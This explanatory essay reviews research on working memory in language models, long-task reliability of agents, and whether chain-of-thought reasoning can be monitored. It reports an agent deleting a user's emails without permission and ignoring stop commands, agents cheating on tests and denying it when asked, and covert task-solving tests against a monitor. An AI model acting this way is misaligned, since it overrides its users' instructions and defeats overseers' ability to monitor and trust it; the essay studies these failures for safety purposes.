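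In the same scores, the correlation between 3-back and reversing 15 digits is −0.04 across all six models. It rises to 0.72 without Qwen2-7B, which was the best at 3-back and failed every reversal. Because one model changes the result this much, it is not safe to conclude from such data that the tests are unrelated or that they agree well.

The other test measured resistance to distraction. The model had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as B B C B B, in which the outer letters called for a different response. Models were right 40% to 60% of the time, and people 93% to 96%. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 47% to 91%, so its poor score without reasoning doesn't mean it always lacks the ability.

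Newer models have also done much better at card sorting. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their own versions of the card test, Raven's matrices and a spatial memory test. The card test was the only one on which most models scored within the human range. De Langis and colleagues suggested that poor mental control, rather than memory, limited language models, but their evidence came from models that are now far behind the newest ones.

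Some evidence suggests that even closely related memory tests measure different things. The two interference scores that Chattaraj and Raj obtained from 39 models correlated at only 0.21. Such a weak correlation would not be unusual in people, whose n-back and span scores are also weakly related.

### How size can make unrelated scores agree

Larger language models are better at most things, so any two tests that both get easier with size will tend to correlate. Suppose that researchers give eight models a backward digit span test and a chemistry test, with these results:

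| Model | Size | Digit lists reversed correctly | Chemistry questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 20% | 20% |
| B | small | 20% | 40% |
| C | small | 40% | 20% |
| D | small | 40% | 40% |
| E | large | 60% | 60% |
| F | large | 60% | 80% |
| G | large | 80% | 60% |
| H | large | 80% | 80% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between digit-reversal and chemistry scores is 0.80, which is higher than most correlations between working memory and fluid intelligence in people. But the correlation is zero within both the small group and the large group. Knowing that a small model reversed 40% of the lists rather than 20%, for example, doesn't help predict its chemistry score. The digit test predicts chemistry scores across the eight models only because both scores vary with model size.

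When models come in many sizes, researchers can estimate the correlation that would remain among models of equal size:

r(X,Y without size) = (r(X,Y) − r(X,size) × r(Y,size)) / √((1 − r(X,size)²) × (1 − r(Y,size)²))

In the example, each test correlates with size at √0.8, or about 0.89, so the numerator is 0.8 − 0.8 and the result is zero.

In De Langis and colleagues' study, too, larger models had longer spans (r = 0.82 between the number of parameters and the average span score). Scores on reversing digits and on card sorting with strategy hints correlate at 0.74, which looks like the link they reported was absent. But both scores also correlate with the logarithm of model size, at 0.90 and 0.88 respectively. Controlling for size changes the correlation between the two tasks from 0.74 to about −0.3. Six models are too few to show that the true value is negative or even small, but these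 results don't support a link beyond size.

A real link between working memory and reasoning would still show after adjusting for size, as long as models of equal size differed in working memory. Even if size improves reasoning only by improving working memory, training will give some models better working memory than others of the same size, and those models should reason better too. Comparing models of similar size is therefore a fairer test than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-5.

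Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds the same problem in much larger collections of scores. Social scientists often use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations among many tests. Such factors may reflect differences in ability among people, but Kearns argues that the main factor in language models' scores is often little more than a measure of size. The single general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues find in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks could likewise reflect size and general training quality rather than anything like human general intelligence.

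In Kearns's alternative, size influences a model's abilities, and those abilities influence its test scores, with some measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard of language models, this approach fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on the relation between size and performance.

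Accounting for model size is hard with the newest models because companies often don't publish it. Newer models also tend to have more and better training data, and many can reason in writing, both of which improve most scores at once. Two models of the same size may therefore differ in nearly every ability for reasons unrelated to working memory.

#### Related models are not independent people

Language models come in families that share much of their design and training data, so their scores are less independent than those of unrelated people. A dozen models may therefore provide far less evidence than a dozen people.

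Suppose that three unrelated models score 2, 4 and 6 on one test and 3, 3 and 6 on another. The correlation is 0.87, but with only three models, two unrelated tests would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a third of the time. Adding four nearly identical relatives of each model provides almost no new information and leaves the correlation at 0.87. Yet a standard significance test that treats the 15 models as independent would put the probability of such a result below 1 in 10,000.

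Gong tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and four Qwen2.5 models, and found that removing the other letters' information helps larger models more. The evidence is a correlation of 0.57 across the 15 models, with a p-value of 0.03. The calculation treats the models as independent, but those in the same family are similar, though not identical, so together they provide as much information as somewhere between three and 15 independent models. Size is also mixed up with family, because the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the largest Qwen2.5 model has 14 billion. Gong's main results are better supported, since they appeared in all three families and came from changes to the models themselves.

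Such changes could let researchers test for a common limit within a single model, which would help because there are few independent models to compare. Researchers could reduce the information about irrelevant items while a model does n-back, then make the equivalent change while the same model reverses digits or reports the last value of a key. If the change improved all three scores but left a chemistry score unchanged, that result would be better evidence of a common limit than a correlation across models. It would also meet Lin's condition that differences in the property cause differences in the score.

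### Whether working memory is a natural kind

The argument so far depends on people having a single property called working memory, even if the tests measure it imperfectly. Gomez-Lavin (2020) disputes this in *Working memory is not a natural kind and cannot explain central cognition*. Philosophers use "natural kind" for a category that reflects a real division in the world rather than just a convenient label. Gold is the usual example. All gold atoms have 79 protons, and knowing that something is gold lets us predict many of its other properties, such as its melting point of about 1,064°C.

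Gomez-Lavin uses an undemanding definition of a natural kind, which requires no essence, only a set of causally connected properties that support predictions. Nearly every theory describes working memory as the maintenance or manipulation of information for a current goal. Gomez-Lavin argues that neither maintenance nor manipulation can make working memory a natural kind.

Almost every mental activity involves keeping some information for a while, so maintenance doesn't identify a distinct system. Neuroscientists once hoped that working memory depended on neurons at the front of the brain that keep firing after a stimulus disappears. They have since found such firing throughout the cortex and in many tasks, and they have also found that the brain can hold information without it.

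Limiting the definition of working memory to manipulating information doesn't help much, because researchers don't agree on what counts as manipulation. Putting letters into alphabetical order is one example, and brain scans might show a pattern of activity that it depends on. But that pattern could be specific to alphabetising and play no part in planning a journey. If manipulation instead includes reasoning in general, working memory can't explain reasoning, because the two terms would mean the same thing.

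In a 2015 book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that working memory is a natural kind because it has a stable set of components, with attention at its core, common to people and some other species. The evidence for several storage mechanisms is a problem for this view, though a defender could reply that attention unites them.

Some psychologists defend the concept on more modest grounds. The Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum* proposes using "working memory" for whatever keeps the information most needed in a current task available for processing. It points to what the tests have in common, but as a description of what the field studies rather than as part of a theory. It also says that the main findings are very consistent. People can remember only a little new information at once, and less while doing something else, especially if the two tasks involve similar material.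 Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about how to explain it.

That is a good reason to keep the term, but it doesn't answer Gomez-Lavin, since several mechanisms could produce the same regular findings. Lee et al. (2026) still ask how far working memory capacity is distinct from the control of attention. Gomez-Lavin is more conciliatory in a later paper, *Working Memory Is as Working Memory Does* (2024), which suggests treating working memory as a collection of ways to maintain and manipulate information. This would help explain why practice on one working memory task does little for people's performance on others. If further training on n-back failed to improve a language model's backward span, the model would resemble people in that respect.

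#### The same dilemma in transformers

Maintenance is, if anything, even less useful for identifying working memory in a transformer, because every word in the context window remains available whether or not the task requires it. Researchers have therefore turned to manipulation. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* recommends its test as a measure of the "working" part of working memory. Haznitrama and colleagues also tried to test manipulation alone.

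In the spatial test by Haznitrama and colleagues, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. People normally have to remember where they have looked, but the models received a complete record of their moves. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with one, so forgetting caused most of their mistakes. Several models did badly on the picture versions despite the record, and the researchers concluded that models have trouble manipulating information they already have.

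Another possible reason is that GPT-5 had trouble reading the picture. When the researchers added text to the picture, GPT-5's score rose in one case from 0.63 to 0.99. The text contained no new information about the state of the game, so GPT-5 could evidently do the manipulation once it had a readable description. Some models also chose boxes that didn't exist, which is a more basic error than losing track of the game.

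Even a cleaner test would not settle what counts as manipulation. Reversing digits, comparing letters at a fixed distance and following a list of swaps all qualify, but the evidence suggests that they make different demands on a transformer. A two-layer network can learn n-back, the letter-comparison task, almost perfectly, but the number of layers needed to track five cups very probably grows with the number of swaps. The shared label "manipulation" is not a reason to expect a model that succeeds at one task to succeed at the other.

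In a transformer, unlike a brain, researchers could find out directly which tasks depend on the same components. They might find that n-back and interference tasks share a limit while state tracking has its own. "Working memory" could then be a useful name for the shared limit, or researchers could drop the term and name each limit separately.

### Giving models a score on a human scale

Some researchers apply a human classification of abilities to AI without first settling these questions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's abilities. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how scores on many tests correlate across people. Working memory is one of ten abilities that each count for up to 10% of a total AGI score.

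GPT-4 scored 27% in total, including 2 of the 10 percentage points available for working memory. GPT-5 scored 57%, including 4 of those 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks down these low working memory scores, which on their own may suggest that both models are poor at keeping track of text.

| Part of the working memory score | Weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | 20% | 100 | 100 |
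| sound | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| images | 40% | 0 | 25 |
| combinations of these | 20% | 0 | 50 |

Both models got full marks for text. GPT-4's overall score is low because it got zero on the other parts, which make up 80% of the total. The 2% therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 can keep track of a long written argument. The 100% for text shows little about this either, because it doesn't distinguish the two models.

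GPT-5's working memory score also depends on how the parts are combined. It is 40 out of 100 with these weights and 43.8 as an unweighted average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also reports a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root and so falls close to zero if any part does. By that method, GPT-5 scores 1.9. If the four parts measured a single ability, their scores would be much closer together and the choice of method would matter less.

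*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) questions whether all ten abilities should count equally. Its example weighting gives working memory 12% and processing speed 6%, partly because of how closely each is linked to general intelligence in people. But that link may be different in language models. People and computers are fast for unrelated reasons, and the same could be true of memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that evidence from people can't establish whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. Lin likewise argues that a test that is valid for people isn't valid for a language model just because the model can produce plausible answers. Small changes to a prompt's format, such as extra spaces, can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, while comparable changes to a question's layout wouldn't affect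 a healthy adult's accuracy that much.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf also warn against judging machines too harshly by human standards. A tester can mistake trouble with an incidental demand of the test for a missing ability, as someone might have done with one Qwen3 model's 0% n-back score. A tester can also dismiss a successful method because people wouldn't use it. People don't do n-back by looking up a letter in a context window, but the method isn't worse for that reason. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that a model which succeeds this way also has the abilities that usually accompany a good n-back score in people.

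Lin recommends developing "computational analogs" of psychological properties, which play the same role in a theory but don't require machines to work as people do. For working memory, researchers could reasonably start with separate measures of how well a model finds the current value among old ones, how much unwritten information it can use at once, and how many dependent steps it can take before it has to write something down. They could then check whether these scores agree among unrelated models of similar size, and whether combining them predicts anything that the separate scores don't.

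## Keeping track during long tasks

A useful memory score would help predict how far a language model can get through a long task before losing track. The simplest prediction doesn't involve memory at all. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, which falls to one half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

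where ln is the natural logarithm. At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets through 69 steps half of the time. At 99.9%, it gets through 693. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can replace 0.5 with 0.8, which leaves only 22 steps at 99% accuracy.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and points out that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of short questions but makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that its accuracy stays constant, but the paper's own experiments show that accuracy doesn't stay constant.

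### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" stands for 12 and "river" for −30, and the user names them in that order, the correct answers are 12 and then −18.

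All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns with no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, either because the text got longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. They counted the answer at turn 100 as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so longer text did some harm, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But inserted errors made these large models less accurate too, at every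 error rate tested, and higher rates did more damage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. Similarly, inserting 1-back answers during n-back made Gemma more likely to do the easier task.

Written reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Telling models to recheck the previous total worked less well, because the checking filled the context window or introduced new mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

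Written reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add up more than six of the listed numbers without it, but with it, at 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. Both models are now more than a year old.

A further test suggests that the difficulty is related to memory. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Operation span also combines storing with processing, but de Langis and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect at it. A high score on that test may therefore indicate little about how long a model can keep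 a running total.

### Different things go wrong at different times

Measuring performance on a long task by a single number of steps can hide which part of the task is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and scored three parts of each reply separately. Without writing out its reasoning, the model had to count the records so far, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

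In 20 runs, the model never made a counting error, and its rate of addition errors stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. However, the chance of a first error in recognising old codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some codes now came from 150 or 300 records earlier. The model also mistook a new code for an old one 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

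Irrelevant text before each record, by contrast, made the count go wrong in all 20 runs but hardly affected addition. Serval acknowledges that the perfect count in the original runs may have come from continuing a pattern. When Serval changed one count in the model's history to a value ten too high, the model continued from the wrong value in every run. A reminder of the true count before each later message corrected the error within two steps. A user who knew only that Qwen3-8B could count 8,000 records without a mistake could not have predicted how easily it could lose count.

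Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b on a task in which every step depends on the one before. The model had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 successive calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model carried four large numbers from one call to the next. It gave the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code. If each call had an independent 99% chance of being correct, only 14% of runs would succeed.

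The formula could still be right, since the model's accuracy per call may have been above 99%. The 34 runs also exclude 71 others in which the model stopped early, got stuck in a loop or was cut off by the researchers. Independent errors would have been scattered, but in seven of the long runs the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64, which it never did in a successful run. This is better evidence that the errors weren't independent.

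The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order. The model had kept the numbers but lost their order, which would count as a binding error in people. Success also collapsed when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Pai and Xian regard that reasoning as the model's working memory. But the model failed just as badly when the same text appeared in its ordinary messages instead, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned in training to rely on its reasoning being in a particular place.

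### When an agent loses its instructions

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools such as a code editor or an email account. When the record of a long session outgrows the context window, the program usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues with the summary in place of the full history. Developers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. This is true forgetting, unlike an n-back error about a letter that is still in the window.

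In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. The agent began deleting emails, and Fortune (2026) reports, from the same series of posts, that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

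Compaction may not explain everything that happened. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent also carried on despite repeated new commands to stop. These may not have reached the model while it was busy, or it may have disregarded them. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is poor evidence that the rule had survived compaction, because Yue's question repeated the rule.

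In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction. Afterward, when a message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. These were 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary had kept the rule requiring permission, and 28 of the 75 in which the rule was missing.

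Restating the rule right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem. In one session the researchers describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating the rule doesn't undo such a change, so the model receives conflicting descriptions of its task.

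#### What summaries tend to leave out

Developers ask models to keep rules in their summaries. For example, the compaction prompt of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), includes a request for "constraints, or user preferences". Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a similar prompt in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that the summaries often left out rules anyway. In one of their tasks, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing its code on it or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth about two.

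On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The figures for late summaries come only from runs with many compactions, so part of the rise may reflect which models those runs used. The researchers also found that cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't cause it to start.

Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened more often. The agents' files were still on disk, so they could see what they had built and what remained to be done, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found the same contrast in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6% of feature requests but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. A user who judged the agent only by the finished program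 could easily miss the loss of these instructions.

These summaries still kept 81% of all user constraints, whereas those that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17%. The situations were very different. Wang, Zhang and colleagues typically put a single rule before about 100,000 tokens of other material, much of it joined together from unrelated conversations, so the rule could reasonably have been read as part of a conversation that was over. With histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one set of tests. A separate program that collected the rules and attached them to each summary kept more than 90% even with the long histories.

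### Lost text and other causes

Agents also lose track when no information has disappeared. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data analysis tasks averaging 33 requests each. Later requests build on earlier ones and sometimes return to an earlier version of the analysis. In a study of film markets, for example, request 24 concerns the current top markets but needs the scores from request 12, which a penalty later changed. Using the newest scores would give the wrong answer.

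The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Among the errors specific to long tasks, the most common was performing a step correctly but starting from an earlier wrong result. Models also often used the wrong version of the analysis. Forgetting earlier information was less common. Later requests also tend to depend on more of the earlier results, so some of the decline would occur even if the model's abilities stayed constant.

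An agent can carry out a step correctly and still get a wrong answer because it started from a wrong result. Sinha and colleagues found a different effect, in which earlier errors make the next step itself more likely to be wrong. Both make a run get worse over time, but correcting the first wrong result would fix only the errors carried forward from it. The table lists four ways an agent can lose track and, for each, an experiment that could identify it.

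| Cause | What has happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| lost text | the instruction or value is no longer in the context window | put it back and see whether the error disappears |
| interference | the right value is there, but the model uses another version | remove or rename the other versions |
| drift | the model has slipped into an easier task or is repeating its own earlier behaviour | replace its earlier answers with correct ones |
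| plain mistake | the model gets a step wrong with everything it needs in view | give it the same step on its own |

Xu and colleagues tried a different remedy. They cleared the agent's stored variables partway through a task and had the agent rebuild them from the conversation. This helped slightly on tasks where the agent had done badly without a reset, and hurt considerably on tasks where it had done well. They interpret this as a sign that resetting removes both errors and useful work. However, they sorted the tasks by their results without a reset and then compared the reset runs with those same results, so chance alone would make some of the worst tasks look better and some of the best look worse on a second attempt.

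An agent's ordinary mistakes can also look like memory failures if it never revisits them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

One study used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that caused the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on this evidence, although it was available to them, as the letters are in n-back. Most of the runs were only tens of steps long and came from older systems. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't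 show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

### How long agents can work reliably

The research organisation METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle, the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs. As of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizons, about 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, though stronger models have come out since.

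These two figures don't fit a constant risk of failure. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds half the time at 14.5 hours should succeed 80% of the time at about 4.7 hours, not one hour. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent may almost always complete some eight-hour tasks and almost never complete others, so a user who needs high reliability has to choose much shorter tasks or know which longer ones the agent can reliably complete.

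The estimates are also often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to a March note from METR (2026), which reported that they rest on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. At the start of the year, few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models, so it is difficult to say where those models' limits are.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) show that how much performance drops on longer tasks depends on the kind of work. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some models also moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks. Adding a simple memory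 system didn't improve results on long tasks for any of the ten models.

### Whether memory scores predict any of this

No published study appears to have tested whether n-back, digit span or interference scores predict success on long agent tasks. Wang and Sun argue that resistance to interference is critical for long reasoning, but they measured only interference. The link is plausible because agents sometimes use the wrong version of a result, but other kinds of error are at least as common.

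The closest evidence concerns the memory systems that developers add to agents, and it is mixed on whether recall predicts performance. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small language model answered questions using a limited store of facts. When the necessary fact reached the model, it answered correctly 71% to 75% of the time, however the store worked, so recall predicted correct answers well. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that a very simple memory system matched more elaborate ones on three standard tests of recall, but the systems differed clearly when an agent had to act on what it remembered. The simple system retrieved rules that the agent then failed to apply, and presenting those rules more clearly closed most of the gap.

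Recall may therefore predict success when a task consists of recalling a fact, but much less when the agent has to notice that a rule applies. A proper test would compare models with similar accuracy on single steps, because a more accurate model will get further for reasons unrelated to memory. It would then check whether models with better interference scores make fewer interference errors, such as using an outdated result, rather than whether they finish more tasks.

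Even a good memory score would not reflect the software around the model. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Pai and Xian got 21 correct codes from gpt-oss-120b on one company's servers and none on another's, where the model rarely finished. In both cases the model doing the task was the same, so its n-back or digit span score could not have predicted the difference.

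## What memory limits imply for reading a model's reasoning

An overseer can't yet predict from memory scores when an agent will go wrong, so they have to watch the work itself, including the text that reasoning models write before they act or answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a limit on memory makes this text worth reading. They write that on hard enough tasks, transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory", and that people can normally understand it. Working memory here means a place to store intermediate results for later steps, which is not what an n-back score measures.

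### What the argument assumes

Suppose that an agent is planning something harmful. For its written reasoning to give the plan away, all of the following must be true:

- The model can take only a limited number of consecutive steps without writing.
- The plan needs more steps than that.
- Whoever reads the text can understand it.
- The written part includes something that reveals the plan.

The limit on steps comes from how information moves through a transformer. If layer 40 computes a result at one token, layers 41 and above can use it at later tokens, but the first 40 layers can't. Only a written token brings a result back to the first layer. An unwritten choice may therefore stay in the cached activations for a long time without giving the model more layers to process it. The theorems on fixed depth support the same conclusion for some tasks, though they rest on a conjecture and don't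 give the limit for any particular model.

It is less certain that dangerous plans need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms probably require it, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But an agent can delete somebody's emails with hardly any reasoning. As people trust agents with more important work, more of the harmful actions agents can take will be simple.

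Models write readable reasoning mainly because they first learned to predict human text. Later training rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is readable. So far, the loss of readability seems modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear, but that people can generally follow it. The institute also has early evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read in later turns of a long task, when an overseer is likely to need it most.

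The weakest assumption is that the text reveals the model's plan. A model may write out arithmetic it can't do silently but leave out why it is doing it. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule this out.

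### Having to write and tending to write

Models also write out their reasoning when they don't need to. They have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, although they could perhaps have exploited it without writing anything first. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it, and they don't know how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

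The difference matters because a model that only tends to write out its reasoning could stop doing so without any change in its abilities. A penalty on long reasoning during training might be enough to cause this. If a model can't do a task without writing, the same penalty would make it fail the task, and its developers would notice.

Comparing a model's performance on the same tasks with and without written reasoning can show whether it needs that reasoning. A model that solves 90% of the problems with reasoning and 88% without it hardly needs the text, however informative it looks. If the score without reasoning is 5% instead, the model probably does need the text, though some of the drop may occur because the model is not used to answering immediately.

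OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that both the tendency and the need have weakened. In one set of tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. At most reasoning lengths, the second model did worse than when it read the reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. In three of the five kinds of task that OpenAI analysed most closely, the gap largely closed when both models' reasoning was long and equal in length. The health questions were one of the two exceptions.

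Asking a model afterward isn't a good substitute for reading its reasoning. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat on tests, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

### How much a model can do without writing

UK AISI measured this with a time horizon like METR's. It gave models competition mathematics problems to solve without written steps, and estimated how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. This time horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, almost nine times as long.

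The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training and remembered the answers. But this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Astra also does far better than Sol on newly invented questions that require several facts in a row. OpenAI likewise found that Astra can do many more tasks without reasoning than its predecessors, including tasks where it must reply at once with a number. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote, "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head."

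Thirty minutes of human work contains less than thirty minutes' worth of consecutive steps, because people spend much of that time on routine algebra and on approaches that fail. A model may recognise the type of problem immediately and try several approaches in parallel. Extra text can help with this parallel work even if its content is irrelevant. Many models from late 2025 do better at mathematics when unrelated filler comes before the answer, because each filler token gives them more activations to compute with, although it doesn't add layers.

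For the same reason, a time horizon measured on mathematics problems can't be applied to other tasks. Following five cups through sixty swaps takes a person a few minutes, but almost every swap depends on the one before. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025 couldn't reliably add more than six listed numbers in one turn without writing out their working, though a person could add that many in well under a minute.

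There is still good evidence that Astra has to write for some tasks. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them without being noticed while it worked on software. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always found the mathematics. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could solve when they were its only task. However, the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than noticing an unknown plan.

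### Opaque serial depth

Testing what a model can do without writing out its reasoning requires a finished model and a choice of problems. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, a measure that researchers can calculate from a model's design. It is the length of the longest chain of computation between one human-readable point and the next.

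Calculating the depth of a network means breaking it into simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as adding two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, a unit that multiplies four inputs by four weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum has a depth of 4. The multiplications count as 1, adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, and the function adds 1. The depth of the network is the longest path through all its layers. In principle, a different arrangement of the same computation could be shallower, so the published figures are upper bounds.

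For Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. These are counts of tiny operations, and thousands of them may amount to a few steps in an argument.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

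depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each vector, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 entries and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 to the depth. The table shows the same example for other designs.

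| Design | Longest path between readable points | Depth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| transformer that reasons in text | one pass through the layers, however much it writes | 8,600 |
| looped transformer that runs its layers twice | two passes through the layers | 17,200 |
| recurrent network | through the layers and along the whole text | over 131,000 |
| transformer that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors | 1,000 passes through the layers | 8.6 million |
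| model with a lasting memory that people can't read | through everything it has ever stored and reused | no fixed limit |

Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead let models write more, which adds steps that people can read.

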